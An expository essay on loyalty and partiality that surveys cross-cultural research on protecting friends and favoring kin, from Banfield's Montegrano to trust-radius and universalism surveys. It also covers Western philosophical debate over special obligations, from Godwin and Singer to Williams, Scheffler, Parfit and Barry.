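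Americans were also far more likely than the Japanese to say that it was loyal to deny having seen the crime, while the Japanese were more likely to say that it was loyal to report it, whoever the offender was. When people described in their own words how they would respond if someone close to them committed a crime, the Japanese were much more likely to try to persuade the offender to put things right, for instance by turning himself in. Americans were more likely to warn him about the police or help him escape. Few in either group mentioned reporting him, and the study found no clear difference between the groups.

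Baldwin and colleagues attribute the contrast to Japanese concern for society as a whole. In support, they found that Japanese participants protected a close offender as much as Americans did when the participants themselves were the victims, which made the matter more private. They also asked 941 Americans to imagine living in a colony on another planet. Participants were less protective when the colony's custom was to consider everyone's interests than when it was to consider one's own and one's friends' interests. But the custom reduced protection equally for close and distant offenders, so this experiment doesn't explain why closeness mattered less in Japan. The studies used convenience samples and were not preregistered.

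In an experiment closer to the car question, *Culture of Silence*, De La Fuente Vilar, Hope and colleagues (2026) asked 163 British and Chinese participants to write a witness statement to the authorities about a road incident. The driver was someone close to them, a stranger from their own culture or a stranger from another culture. British participants reported more correct details than Chinese participants. Participants gave somewhat more information about the driver from another culture, but their relationship to the driver had no statistically significant effect, and neither did its interaction with participants' culture.

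If the study had not included strangers, a researcher could easily have mistaken the Chinese participants' shorter statements for a sign of loyalty. Writing in English may also have shortened their statements, although every participant had passed a language test. The failure to find an effect of closeness is weaker evidence, because the researchers had calculated that they needed 206 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. Participants also had nothing at stake when they invented a statement about an imaginary driver, and a witness whose friend faces prison might leave out much more.

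### How to read a survey of loyalty

Two surveys of the same people can rank countries in opposite orders if one asks what people would do and the other asks what they should do. Suppose that in one country 70 percent of people would lie for a friend and 30 percent think they should, while in another 50 percent would and 45 percent think they should. The first country looks more particularist in a survey about conduct, and the second in a survey about principles. Miller and Bersoff asked what a person ought to do, while the Japanese study asked what participants would do, so their results may differ partly because of the question and not only because India differs from Japan.

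Trompenaars's scoring of the car question combines a friend's right to expect help with the respondent's prediction of what he would do. Neither is quite the same as what the respondent thinks he should do. A man who would lie for his friend but be ashamed of it can therefore get the same score as one who would be ashamed not to lie. The difference doesn't matter to a court deciding how far to trust a friend's testimony, because both men will lie. But an employer writing a rule against hiring relatives needs to consider it. A manager who thinks she shouldn't favor her cousin may be glad not to have to decide, while one who thinks she should may look for a way around the rule.

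## Why societies differ: family ties, trust and public institutions

Some researchers explain differences between societies by how families are organized, others by how far people trust strangers, and others by whether courts and officials treat people fairly. These explanations are hard to separate because strong clans, distrust of strangers and weak courts often occur in the same places. The debate began with a study of a village where families were small but people still did little for anyone outside them.

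### Amoral familism in a southern Italian village

In the 1950s, the American social scientist Edward Banfield studied Chiaromonte, a poor village near Potenza that he called Montegrano. He wanted to know why its people did so little together to improve their lives. In *The Moral Basis of a Backward Society* (1958), he proposed that they behaved as if following a rule to "maximize the material, short-run advantage of the nuclear family" and assume that everyone else will do the same. He called this amoral familism. The villagers had moral standards at home, and "amoral" described only how they dealt with people outside the household.

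The familist rule combines a preference for one's own family with an expectation that others will act the same way. A villager who cares only about his family won't help mend the road. Neither will one who is willing to help but doesn't expect his neighbors to turn up, so an observer can't tell from their behavior which of them is the familist.

*The Never-Ending Debate about the Moral Basis of a Backward Society* (Ferragina, 2009) sets out Banfield's evidence. The village had no newspaper, no charities and only one club. Its schools were in poor condition, and its votes swung from election to election. Banfield also gave villagers a psychological test that asked them to make up stories about pictures, and only two or three of the 320 stories were positively happy.

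Banfield considered six other explanations, which Contemporary Thinkers' *Edward Banfield* lists as poverty, ignorance, exploitation by the upper class, conservatism, distrust of the state and fatalism. He thought each was only partly right. The villagers limited their family size to give their sons a better future, so they could evidently plan ahead when it benefited their own family.

The main objection is that poverty and land tenure made it sensible for each family to look after itself, so no special ethos is needed to explain the villagers' conduct. Manlio Rossi-Doria, the agrarian economist who had helped Banfield look for a village, argued that southern peasants had become day laborers who depended on the whims of absentee landowners. In his account, the land reform of 1950 gave them small, scattered plots but little credit or technical help, so they competed for land instead of cooperating.

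The anthropologist Sydel Silverman (1968), who had done fieldwork in the province of Perugia, argued, according to Ferragina, that Banfield's theory fitted only certain backward zones and not southern Italy as a whole. The sociologist Alessandro Pizzorno asked why villagers should form associations that could achieve nothing. He suggested that Banfield would have written a different theory if a member of parliament in Rome had got the villagers a road and a hospital.

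Banfield partly agreed with the economic objection. He traced the ethos to a high death rate, the conditions of land tenure and the absence of extended families, and he gave most weight to the last. But he expected the ethos to persist even after those conditions changed.

Some of the evidence also counts against the rule itself. Banfield asked 28 villagers whether they preferred a man who cheats on his wife or one who steals, and 15 chose the adulterer. A later critic, Colombis, pointed out that adultery harms a man's own family while theft harms a stranger, so this is a strange answer from people who supposedly care only about their families. Miller (1974), in *Are familists amoral?*, reported on research in a southern Italian village where the rule did not accurately describe the villagers' ethos or how they approached people outside the family. Banfield's observation that people in Montegrano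 rarely cooperated is therefore much better supported than his explanation. Montegrano was poor, remote and badly governed, so studying it alone could not show which of these mattered.

### Whom people mean by "most people"

Survey researchers have tried to measure expectations directly by asking whether most people can be trusted or whether one needs to be very careful. But one respondent may take "most people" to mean her neighbors, and another may take it to mean strangers in a distant city. The radius of trust is how far a person's trust extends beyond family and acquaintances. People in two countries can answer the survey question the same way and still have very different radii of trust.

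*How General Is Trust in "Most People"?* (Delhey, Newton and Welzel, 2011) used the World Values Survey to estimate the radius of trust in 51 countries, meaning how wide a circle of people respondents have in mind when they say that "most people" can be trusted. Respondents also said how far they trusted their family, their neighbors, people they knew, people they were meeting for the first time, people of another religion and foreigners. If those who say "most people" can be trusted are mainly those who trust strangers and foreigners, the phrase must include strangers in that country. It has a narrower meaning if they are mainly those who trust their neighbors. In 41 of the 51 countries, "most people" referred mostly to outsiders, so the standard question usually measures trust beyond people's own circle. But allowing for the radius moved some countries a long way in the ranking.

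China, the best-known case, had repeatedly ranked among the most trusting countries in surveys using the standard question. But Welzel said in The Local's *Survey* (2011), a news report on the study, that South Koreans had the narrowest radius of trust, followed by Thais and Chinese, who trusted familiar people but not strangers. China's high score had overstated how much its people trust strangers. Correcting for this lowers its rank, and Sweden, Switzerland and Norway came top. Steinhardt and Delhey's *Chasing a phantom* found no decline in social trust in China between 1990 and 2020, so its narrow radius does not appear to follow a recent collapse in trust.

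Later researchers often measure the radius of trust more simply, by subtracting average trust in the three unfamiliar groups from average trust in the three familiar ones. They interpret a small difference as a wide radius. But someone who trusts nobody also shows no difference, so this measure needs to be read alongside the overall level of trust.

### From marriage bans to impersonal morality

Banfield thought that people learned to act together in extended families, and that Montegrano suffered from having so few. A more recent theory treats strong extended families as the obstacle to wider cooperation. *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation* (Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues, 2019) argues that farming favored clans, cousin marriage and households of several related families, which helped larger groups defend land and organize work. People who depend on such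 a group benefit from being loyal and obedient, and have less reason to trust outsiders.

The medieval Western Church, which became the Roman Catholic Church, broke these groups up. It first banned certain marriages that kept families allied, such as a widow's marriage to her late husband's brother. Early in the second millennium, it extended the ban on marrying relatives as far as sixth cousins. It also promoted marriage by choice, often required newlyweds to set up their own household, and ended legal adoption and polygamy. Many lineages then died out because they had no legitimate heir. By 1500, much of Europe lived in nuclear households with weak ties to wider kin. Schulz and colleagues argue that people who grew up this way became more individualistic, less conforming, and fairer and more trusting toward strangers.

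To test this, the researchers calculated how long each country's population had been exposed to the Western Church, allowing for migration after 1500. They measured kinship by rates of cousin marriage and by an index that also covers polygamy, shared households, clans and marriage within the community. They combined 17 outcomes, including nepotism, blood donation and honesty in a dice game, into one scale of individualistic and impersonal psychology. The rank correlation between exposure to the Western Church and this scale was 0.63. Exposure to the Eastern Church, which never adopted the broad ban on cousin marriage, was much more weakly related to the outcomes, and this relationship disappeared once the researchers controlled for geography. This suggests that the marriage rules mattered more than Christianity in general, although the Eastern Church reached fewer countries.

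One of the 17 outcomes was the car question, for which Schulz and colleagues had answers from 43 countries. They describe the pedestrian as killed, though the original question doesn't specify his injuries. In countries with longer exposure to the Western Church, people were less willing to lie for the friend. The intensity of kinship is supposed to explain this link, but it did not significantly predict the answers. The researchers point out that the sample was small and mostly European, with little variation in kinship, so an imprecise estimate is unsurprising. That is a reasonable defense, but the role of kinship remains unproven for the question most directly about loyalty to a friend. The researchers allow that the Church might have influenced people in other ways, for instance through its courts and written law.

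Countries also differ in many ways besides kinship, so the researchers compared regions within European countries, using the spread of bishoprics between 550 and 1500 to date the Church's arrival. Regions with longer exposure to the Church had weaker kinship and more fairness and trust toward strangers. The researchers also compared the adult children of immigrants living in the same European country. Those whose parents came from places with longer exposure or weaker kinship were more inclined to trust strangers and treat them fairly. They live under the same courts and police, so current institutions can't easily explain the difference.

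Enke (2017), in *Kinship, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Moral Systems*, used a related measure of how tight kinship was among people's ancestors, based on the family structure, marriage and descent practices of 1,311 pre-industrial ethnic groups. People whose ancestors had tight kinship trust their own group more and strangers less, and cheat outsiders more in experiments. In countries with tighter ancestral kinship, firms also give more management jobs to relatives. Enke interprets these patterns as reflecting different ways of keeping people cooperative. Societies with tight kinship rely on loyalty, shame, revenge and strong village institutions, while those with loose kinship rely more on guilt, universal values and a readiness to punish wrongs done to others. The tight-kinship system makes heavy moral demands on its members, so "amoral" would be a poor description of it.

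Montegrano fits this theory badly. Banfield counted 809 nuclear families and 67 extended ones, so 92 percent of families had the structure that is supposed to encourage trust in strangers. Ferragina also cites historical work showing that nuclear families once prevailed in northern Italy too, although the north developed very differently. Nuclear families may make impersonal trust easier, but they evidently don't guarantee it.

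### Splitting $1,000 in sixty countries

Trust is partly a belief about how strangers behave, so it is an imperfect guide to how much people care about them. *Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025) measured universalist altruism more directly. Its data come from the Global Universalism Survey, which was part of the 2020 Gallup World Poll and covered about 64,000 people in nationally representative samples from 60 countries.

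Respondents divided a hypothetical $1,000, or an equivalent sum adjusted for national income, between two people with the same standard of living, one a member of an in-group and the other a random stranger from the respondent's country. The in-group member could be a relative, a friend, a neighbor, or someone who shared the respondent's religion or ethnic background, and each respondent answered for two of these. They then divided the money between a stranger from their own country and a stranger from anywhere in the world. They could keep none of it, so selfish people had no reason to answer differently from generous ones.

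The researchers use a simple model to interpret the split. A respondent gives weight *a* to the in-group member's welfare and weight *b* to the stranger's. If welfare rises with the logarithm of money, so that each extra dollar matters less, her best choice is to give the in-group member a share of *a*/(*a* + *b*). Doubling both weights leaves this share unchanged, so the split measures how much she favors her in-group, not how kind she is overall. Someone who gives the stranger 26 percent weights the in-group member's welfare nearly three times as heavily as the stranger's. For someone who gives 46 percent, the ratio is about 1.2.

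At the two ends of the ranking, the more distant person received an average of around 26 percent of the money in China, India and Israel, and 46 percent in Ethiopia. Across all countries, 26 percent of respondents always split the money equally, while 17 percent gave the more distant person no more than a fifth. People favored relatives most in 55 of the 60 countries. A respondent's country explained only 8.4 percent of the variation in individual scores, so a Chinese respondent and an Ethiopian one could easily give the same answer.

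Half the respondents were asked to do what they thought was morally right, and they gave the in-group only 0.6 percentage points less than the others did. The gap between what people said they would do and what they said they should do was much larger in the experiments on shielding offenders. Most people who favor their in-group in the money task evidently think it is right to do so, perhaps because nobody has committed a crime and the stranger has no prior claim to the money.

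Universalism was slightly lower in richer countries (its correlation with income per person was −0.24). The correlation was −0.43 for splits between an in-group member and a fellow citizen, and close to zero for splits between a fellow citizen and a foreigner. These results contradict the common view that rich Western countries are unusually universalist. Social trust, by contrast, is higher in wealthier countries, according to Pew Research Center's *Where most people trust others and where they don’t around the world*.

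The evidence for the kinship theory is stronger when countries are compared with others at a similar income. Cappelen and colleagues found that controlling for income strengthened the correlation between ancestral kinship tightness and universalism from −0.18 to −0.42. More universalist countries also had a smaller gap between trust in familiar and unfamiliar people, and the same adjustment strengthened that correlation from −0.41 to −0.64.

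All the answers were hypothetical, although people who gave more to strangers were somewhat more likely to say they had helped one in the past month. A bigger problem is that 11 percent of the decisions gave less to the in-group member than to the stranger. Among respondents who made such decisions, those who supposedly gave more to strangers were less likely to say they had helped one, which suggests that they or the interviewer had reversed the numbers. The researchers therefore switched the numbers back for 6.8 percent of respondents. Most results were very similar without this correction.

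### Why the car and the money give different rankings

The table compares ten countries' scores on the car question, from the 1997 edition of Trompenaars's book, with their places in the money survey.

| Country | Universalist answers to the car question (%) | Place in the money survey (1 = most universalist of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 97 | 33 |
| USA | 93 | 19 |
| Czech Republic | 83 | 37 |
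| France | 73 | 41 |
| Japan | 68 | 49 |
| Indonesia | 57 | 51 |
| China | 47 | 60 |
| Russia | 44 | 48 |
| South Korea | 37 | 35 |
| Venezuela | 32 | 23 |

The two rankings have a correlation of only about 0.2. Venezuela comes last on the car question but ahead of Switzerland in the money survey, where South Korea also ranks much higher. Without these two countries, the correlation would be about 0.8. China, for example, ranks low on both.

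One hypothesis is that the money survey measures altruism, while the car question also measures confidence in the law. Distrust of the courts can lead a witness to lie, but it does not affect how someone divides money between a friend and a stranger. If the hypothesis is right, countries where people distrust the courts will rank lower on the car question than in the money survey.

Venezuela's position would make sense if its managers distrusted the courts, but the scores don't show whether they did. Cappelen and colleagues also compared universalism with how well countries protect property rights and with other national characteristics, and most of the correlations were insignificant. This fits the first half of the hypothesis, since a measure of altruism alone need not correlate with the quality of a country's courts, but it provides no evidence that confidence in the law affects answers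 to the car question.

Other differences could produce the same pattern. Employees of international companies answered the car question in the 1990s, while members of the general population answered the money survey in 2020 and 2021. Giving a friend $700 of one's own money wrongs nobody, unlike lying in court, which wrongs a victim. The overall money ranking also depends partly on generosity to foreigners, which has little to do with loyalty to a friend.

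A fairly simple experiment could settle whether people's willingness to lie for a driver reflects partiality or distrust of the law. Researchers would tell participants, at random, that the driver is a friend or a stranger and that the court is honest or corrupt. If people were more willing to lie for friends and strangers alike when the court was corrupt, the increase would reflect distrust.

### Diplomats who didn't have to pay

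Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, compared the unpaid parking tickets of United Nations diplomats in New York. The diplomats came from many countries and faced the same parking laws, but immunity let them all ignore the fines. Those from more corrupt countries ran up more unpaid tickets. If only enforcement kept people law-abiding, diplomats from every country would have parked illegally about equally often, so they had apparently brought their habits from home.

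In 2002, the city gained the power to take away offenders' diplomatic plates, and unpaid violations fell almost to nothing. The diplomats had not had time to acquire new values, so norms made a large difference before the city could punish them but a much smaller one afterward.

Among other outcomes, Schulz and colleagues examined unpaid parking tickets per diplomat from 149 countries, and found that intensive kinship predicted more of them. But a diplomat who parks illegally is usually helping himself rather than his relatives. Parking tickets measure respect for an impersonal rule, which someone can lack without being especially loyal to anyone. Diplomats are also an unusual group, and a corrupt government may choose them for their connections, so their behavior may reflect a country's elite more than its people.

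The passenger in the car question resembles a diplomat before 2002 because he runs little risk if he lies. A court with no other evidence of the driver's speed can't punish perjury the way a city can remove the plates from a car it sees parked illegally, so the court depends far more on what the witness thinks is right.

### Whether weak states make families strong

Much of the evidence linking kinship to distrust also fits the reverse explanation, that distrust leads people to rely on kin. People whose courts don't enforce contracts and whose officials want bribes have good reason to deal with relatives, who are easier to find and shame if they cheat. Ferragina describes Italian scholars who saw strong families as a support against weak public institutions. Reliance on kin and weak institutions can also reinforce each other. A villager who expects officials to favor their own families will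 turn to a relative in office, and an official whose relatives all expect favors will find it hard to treat everyone else fairly.

This objection to the kinship theory can be partly answered. Modern courts cannot have caused medieval marriage bans, so the weakness of today's states doesn't explain the link between the Church and modern attitudes. But Schulz and colleagues admit that without a decisive natural experiment it is hard to prove that the bans changed attitudes by changing kinship. The findings on immigrants' children are not conclusive either. Their parents may have learned caution under a corrupt government and passed it on, in which case the children inherited the effects of a weak state along with any norms of kinship.

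Political experience may shape partiality within a lifetime. Cappelen and colleagues compared age groups within countries that had moved into or out of democracy at different times, and found that people who had spent more of their lives under democracy were more universalist. Migrants from more democratic countries were also more universalist than other migrants in the same host country. These results support the idea that institutions affect partiality, but they are not statistically significant unless the reversed answers are corrected.

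Eastern and western Germany had a long common history before living under different governments for four decades, so older family traditions can't easily explain the difference in trust between them. In the ranking of trust corrected for radius, western Germany came seventh and eastern Germany eleventh. Delhey told The Local that the socialist state had been very suspicious of its citizens and had created a general climate of distrust. But the gap was small, and eastern Germany still ranked above most of the other countries in the study, so forty years under that state had not left its people with the level of trust typical of post-communist countries.

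## Whether special obligations can be justified: the Western debate

A person's upbringing may explain why they put their family first without justifying it. Western philosophers have argued about whether anything does justify it, as Confucians and Mohists did in China long before them. Partialists hold that some partiality is right in itself, while impartialists hold that it is right only when it follows from principles that count everyone equally. A few impartialists think that very little partiality can be justified this way.

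### Godwin's fire and Singer's pond

William Godwin, the English founder of philosophical anarchism, gave the impartialist challenge its best-known form in his *Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793). Godwin imagined a fire from which a rescuer can save only one person, either Archbishop Fénelon or a chambermaid. Fénelon is about to write *Telemachus*, a book that Godwin believed had cured thousands of readers of error and vice. Godwin concluded that the rescuer should save Fénelon even if the chambermaid is the rescuer's mother.

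The argument has three premises. Justice requires me to do as much good as I can. Saving Fénelon does more good than saving the chambermaid. Her being my mother changes neither her worth nor the good her life does for others. Someone who thinks he owes his mother a rescue can accept the second and third premises, but he rejects the first because he doesn't believe the amount of good he does is all that matters.

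Godwin anticipated the reply that a son owes his parents gratitude. His answer appears in *Principles of Society*, the second book of the *Enquiry*, in a later edition that replaces the chambermaid with a valet and the mother with a father. Godwin argues that a benefactor deserves regard for his virtue, which is the same whether he helped me or someone else. Two men can't both be right to prefer their own benefactors, since the benefactors can't each be better than the other. But this assumes that preferring someone means judging him to be the better man. Two debtors can each be right to repay their own creditor without comparing the creditors' characters. Godwin had defined justice as treatment that depends only on the receiver's properties and the giver's capacity, so his definition already excluded any tie between them.

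By 1800 Godwin regretted his "unqualified condemnation of the private affections", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000). He came to think that in ordinary life affection motivates people to do good and helps them see how, but he never changed his mind about whom to save from the fire.

Singer (1972) wrote *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* when at least nine million refugees from East Bengal lacked food, shelter and medical care. He argued that suffering and death from such causes are bad, and that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering by giving to relief the money they would spend on clothes they don't need. He concluded that they are wrong not to give, though most people regard giving as optional charity.

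Singer supported the principle with the example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. A passer-by ought to wade in, even though he will get his clothes muddy. It makes no difference whether the child is ten yards or ten thousand miles away, or whether other people are doing nothing. Singer also rejected the argument that nobody need give more than £5 because £5 from everyone would be enough for the refugees. Not everyone will give £5, so a larger gift would prevent more suffering.

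Singer (2004) wrote in *Outsiders* that, as far as he knew, nobody had disputed the claim that distance in itself makes no moral difference. But distance is different from relationship. A woman whose son lives in Australia can accept Singer's claim and still think she owes her son more than she owes a stranger next door.

Singer also offered a weaker principle, which requires us to prevent something very bad only if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. If neglecting her son is morally significant, this version does not override her duty to him. Singer said his argument needed only the weaker version, which is enough to condemn buying clothes for show. The stronger version could require her to give until she and her dependents suffered as much as the people she was helping. The argument for giving up luxuries is therefore much more secure than any argument for giving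 up special obligations.

### One thought too many

The British philosopher Bernard Williams objected to the way such theories make people think. His *Persons, Character and Morality*, reprinted in a 1981 collection, discusses a man who can rescue only one of two people in danger, one of them his wife. Some philosophers would give the man a principle that permits him to choose her. Williams answered that the man would then have "one thought too many". His wife might hope that he would save her simply because she was his wife, without also thinking that morality permits husbands to do so.

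This is a good point about motives, since a husband who consults a principle before he jumps in seems to lack something that a loving husband has. But a principle may still make his act right. A parent can feed a hungry child without thinking about the duties of parents, and those duties may still explain why it would be wrong to let the child starve. The remark also doesn't settle whether the man should save his wife if he could save five strangers instead, or whether he may push a stranger off a raft to make room for her. He would think "She's my wife" in all these cases, but that thought can't justify everything he might do for her.

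Some readers think Williams was making a broader objection. *Integration and authority* (2018) argues that his main concern was how a moral theory could form part of a recognizably human life, and that Kantian replies about emergencies miss this. Marshall (2025) interprets Williams's related objection about integrity as a claim about authority. On this reading, even if people have reasons to follow impartial morality, those reasons can't make them ignore the reasons their own commitments give them. This is a much stronger claim, and the case of the drowning wife does little to support it, because most impartial theories would let her husband save her anyway. Testing it calls for a case in which impartial morality requires him to let her drown, and many people will be less sure that he should save her then.

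### Partiality as a means to the general good

Consequentialists can accept what Williams said about motives and defend partiality by its results. In *Consequentialism and Partiality*, Jeske (2020) describes how the classical utilitarians Mill and Sidgwick treated favoring people close to us as a rule of thumb that does the most good. Later philosophers worked out why this might be so.

Peter Railton, an American philosopher, distinguished what makes an act right from how a person decides what to do. In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), he described a sophisticated consequentialist, who wants her life to do as much good as possible but doesn't calculate when calculating would do harm. She loves her friends for themselves, but she would change how she lived if she came to think it morally indefensible.

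In Railton's example, Juan makes an extra trip to see his wife, Linda, because she is feeling low. The fare could have paid for a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton allowed that the trip may be wrong by the consequentialist standard even though Juan has the character he ought to have. He therefore defended Juan's character but not everything Juan does because of it. Even that defense depends on the facts, since Juan ought to try to care less about Linda if doing so would let him save many lives. He may not be able to, because, as the philosopher James Griffin observes in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people can't take up and drop partiality at will.

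The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson based his defense on what people know. In *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Nearest and Dearest Objection* (1991), he argued that people should choose the act with the best expected results, given the evidence they have. In his example, a doctor has three drugs. One will certainly relieve her patient's condition, one would cure him completely, and one would kill him. If she can't tell the last two apart, she should prescribe the first, though she knows that one of the others would do more good. People are in a similar position with strangers, whose needs they often have to guess.

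Suppose a woman can spend Saturday helping her brother with his tax return, which is certain to do 10 units of good. If she helps a stranger instead, she has one chance in five of doing 30 units of good and four chances in five of doing 5 units of harm by meddling. The expected value of helping the stranger is 0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 5, or 2 units, so she should help her brother. But if a charity tells her what the stranger needs, and her chance of success rises to one half, the expected value becomes 12.5 units and she should help the stranger. Writing about famine relief, Singer had already admitted that knowing more about people nearby might once have justified helping them first, but argued that experts on the spot could now direct aid to a refugee almost as effectively.

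The political theorist Robert Goodin explained special duties as a division of labor. He argued in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988) that everyone has general duties to everyone else, and that these are more likely to be fulfilled if particular people each take responsibility for a share. A hospital, for example, assigns each patient to a doctor, who owes her own patients special attention even though they matter no more than other patients. On this view, states are responsible for their citizens for a similar reason.

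Godwin had made nearly the same argument. He thought that as long as society provided for people so irregularly, dividing those in need among those who could help would ensure that each of them had somebody to turn to. He therefore accepted that people should ordinarily provide for their own families first, but warned that more urgent cases would constantly override this.

Goodin's account depends on whether the division of labor works. If a doctor falls ill, her colleagues must look after her patients, and if a child's parents can't feed him, other people must. If nobody has the job of protecting a person, that person has a claim on everyone. The account can therefore justify ordinary family duties while condemning a world in which some families have ten times as much to share as others. It also implies, oddly, that an efficient agency could take over a mother's duty to her child without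 loss.

### Projects, relationships and persons

Partialists look for a reason that would still hold after such changes in the facts. The philosopher Simon Keller, in *Partiality* (2013), sorted their answers by whether they find that reason in a person's projects, in her relationships, or in the value of the people she cares about.

Williams gave the first answer. He argued that some commitments, including love for particular people, give a person a reason to go on living, and that it would be absurd to ask her to set them aside whenever impartial calculation went against them. This explains why she is permitted to devote herself to her children, but not why she is obligated to. If a father has no interest in his daughter, neglecting her frustrates none of his projects, yet he still owes her care. Another problem is that some people build their lives around projects that nobody should respect.

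In *Relationships and Responsibilities* (1997), Samuel Scheffler argued that people who value a friendship for its own sake see their friend's needs as giving them reasons to act that other people's needs don't. They have special responsibilities whenever they have good reason to value a relationship, even if they don't value it, so a father who is indifferent to his child still has responsibilities to that child. Niko Kolodny developed a related view in *Love as Valuing a Relationship* (2003). If a man loved his wife only for her wit, he would have reason to leave her for someone wittier, but the life they have shared gives him a reason to love her that he doesn't have to love a wittier woman.

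Keller preferred the third answer, that a daughter who visits her sick father is responding to his value as a person. She is usually thinking about him, and he might be hurt to learn that she came for the sake of their relationship. But the man in the next bed is equally valuable, so her father's value alone doesn't explain why she owes him more. Keller replied that the relationship puts her in a position where she must respond to her father's value in special ways, though the relationship itself is not what she cares about. This is a plausible description of love. But whose value she must respond to in this way still depends on the relationship, so in practice the second and third answers will often support the same acts.

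All three have trouble justifying the judgment, made by participants in an experiment, that John had a greater duty to help a cousin he hadn't spoken to in years than to help a stranger. He has no project that involves her and hardly any relationship with her to value, and she is worth no more as a person than anyone else. Either descent alone creates an obligation, which needs its own argument, or participants were relying on a social rule that relatives help each other, which Goodin could easily explain.

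### Two objections to special duties

Scheffler also set out two objections to the duties he was defending. One, the voluntarist objection, is that special duties are burdens nobody should have to bear without agreeing to them. On this view, a woman who didn't choose her brother has no duty to give up her Saturdays for him unless she agreed to it.

One reply is that people have many duties they never agreed to. The passer-by didn't consent to rescue the drowning child, and few people think this excuses him. But unlike general duties, which leave people free to decide whom to be close to, an unchosen special duty can tie someone to a person who mistreats her. Scheffler's own view partly answers this worry, because it holds that a relationship creates responsibilities for someone only if she has reason to value it. An abusive father can't claim his daughter's care just because he is her father,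 though the view doesn't free her from responsibilities to her brother just because he is dull.

According to the distributive objection, special duties benefit people who are already fortunate in their friends and families, at the expense of those who aren't. Scheffler imagined Alice, Beth and Carla, who at first have no special ties. Alice and Beth then form a bond that requires them to put each other first.

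Suppose Alice, Beth and Carla each have 10 hours of help to give. At first each divides her hours equally between the other two, so everyone receives 10. Once Alice and Beth become close, each gives 8 hours to the other and 2 to Carla, while Carla still gives 5 to each of them. Alice and Beth now receive 13 hours each, and Carla receives 4. Alice and Beth also have a friendship, which Carla lacks.

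Consent doesn't answer this objection. Alice and Beth may have chosen their bond freely, but Carla didn't choose to lose 6 hours of help. Requiring consent may even leave her worse off, since people will choose ties with those who have the most to offer. A better reply is to limit what friends may do for each other before they have met their duties to everyone else. If both must first make sure Carla gets 8 hours, each can still give the other 6. Taxes and public services work roughly this way, since they take a share from everyone and leave people free to favor whom they like with the rest. The objection therefore shows that special duties need limits, and it is strongest in societies where connections decide who gets medical treatment or a job.

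### The parents' dilemma

Favoring one's own family or friends can also leave them worse off. The British philosopher Derek Parfit described how in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose two parents who cannot communicate must each choose between giving her own child a benefit of 10 and giving the other's child a benefit of 20. If both favor their own child, each child receives 10, but if both favor the other's child, each receives 20.

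| | B helps her own child | B helps A's child |
|---|---|---|
| **A helps her own child** | A's child 10, B's child 10 | A's child 30, B's child 0 |
| **A helps B's child** | A's child 0, B's child 30 | A's child 20, B's child 20 |

Whatever B does, A's child gets 10 more if A helps him herself, and the same is true for B. If both do what is best for their own child, both children get 10, when they could have had 20. Two impartial parents would have avoided this problem, because each would have given the larger benefit.

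Parfit concluded that common-sense morality is self-defeating in such cases. It gives each parent the aim of helping her own child, but when all parents follow it successfully, every child does worse. He thought it should be revised so that parents in this position all help each other's children.

But parents can escape the dilemma without being perfectly impartial. If A gives her own child's welfare *w* times the weight of another child's, she compares 10*w* with 20, and helps B's child as long as *w* is less than 2. Even completely partial parents can cooperate if they meet repeatedly. Suppose each helps the other's child until the other parent fails to do the same, then stops for good. A parent who breaks the arrangement gains 10 at once but loses 10 in every later round, so keeping to it is at least as good for her own child whenever the chance of another round is one half or more.

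The dilemma also disappears if each parent can do more good for her own child than for the other's. Jackson thought people were usually in that position. Parfit's argument therefore counts against partiality mainly where strangers could do more for one's family than one could oneself. Hiring may be such a case. When all managers appoint their relatives, every family can end up worse off if badly run firms harm each family more than the jobs help it. A rule against favoring relatives that binds all managers would then serve even people who care only about their kin.

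### When a friend asks for something wrong

In *Friendship and Moral Danger* (2000), Dean Cocking and Jeanette Kennett disputed a view that goes back to Aristotle, on which the best friendships are between good people and so can't lead them astray. They argued that friends are especially open to being moved by each other's interests, and that nothing in friendship ensures that those interests are morally acceptable. They used an example from the film *Death in Brunswick*, in which a cook called Carl accidentally kills a man and his friend Dave agrees to help him get rid of the body. On their account, Dave may act wrongly by helping Carl and still be a good friend.

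Whether friendship can *require* wrongdoing depends on what "require" means. Being a good friend has its own standards, as being a good salesman does, and Dave might fall short of them if he refused to help, but it doesn't follow that he morally ought to. Cocking and Kennett argue convincingly that the standards of friendship and morality can conflict. Still, a partialist who thinks friendship creates real moral duties needn't think these outweigh what Dave owes to the dead man's family. Similarly, the passenger whose friend hit a pedestrian may have a moral reason to protect the driver and a stronger one to tell the court the truth.

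One could also reply that Carl is a poor friend for asking, since he makes Dave risk prison and Dave will lose something whether he agrees or refuses. That criticism is often fair, but the conflict doesn't depend on Carl's asking, because Dave can see that his friend is desperate without being asked.

### Why office changes the case

Brian Barry thought that partialists and impartialists were often arguing about different things. In *Justice as Impartiality* (1995), he distinguished impartial decisions from impartial rules, much as Hooker does, and called them first-order and second-order impartiality. His test for a rule is whether free and equal people could reasonably reject it. Attacks on Godwin apply to first-order impartiality, but not to second-order impartiality.

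Barry's test explains why officials may not favor their own, even though parents may. Someone with no connections could reasonably reject a rule that let judges favor their friends, since he would have to obey their rulings and would seldom benefit from the favoritism. A stranger has a much weaker complaint against a mother who feeds her own child first, because the same rule gives his mother a reason to feed him. A stranger with no family is in Carla's position and needs some other protection, but that doesn't require every mother to be impartial.

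Godwin used the comparison with a judge to support impartiality in general. When the clergyman Samuel Parr attacked the fire example in 1800, Godwin wished he had instead used the story of Brutus, who had his two sons executed. But Brutus was a consul of Rome, and his sons had plotted against the republic he governed. One can admire him for refusing to bend the law for his family without concluding that a private citizen should leave his mother in a fire.

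### The order of love in 2025

The dispute reached the news in January 2025, when US Vice President J. D. Vance defended the government's immigration policy on television. He said it was a Christian idea that people should love their family first, then their neighbors, community and fellow citizens, and only after that turn to the rest of the world. He later called this *ordo amoris*, the order of love, and asked whether anyone really thought he owed a distant stranger as much as his own children.

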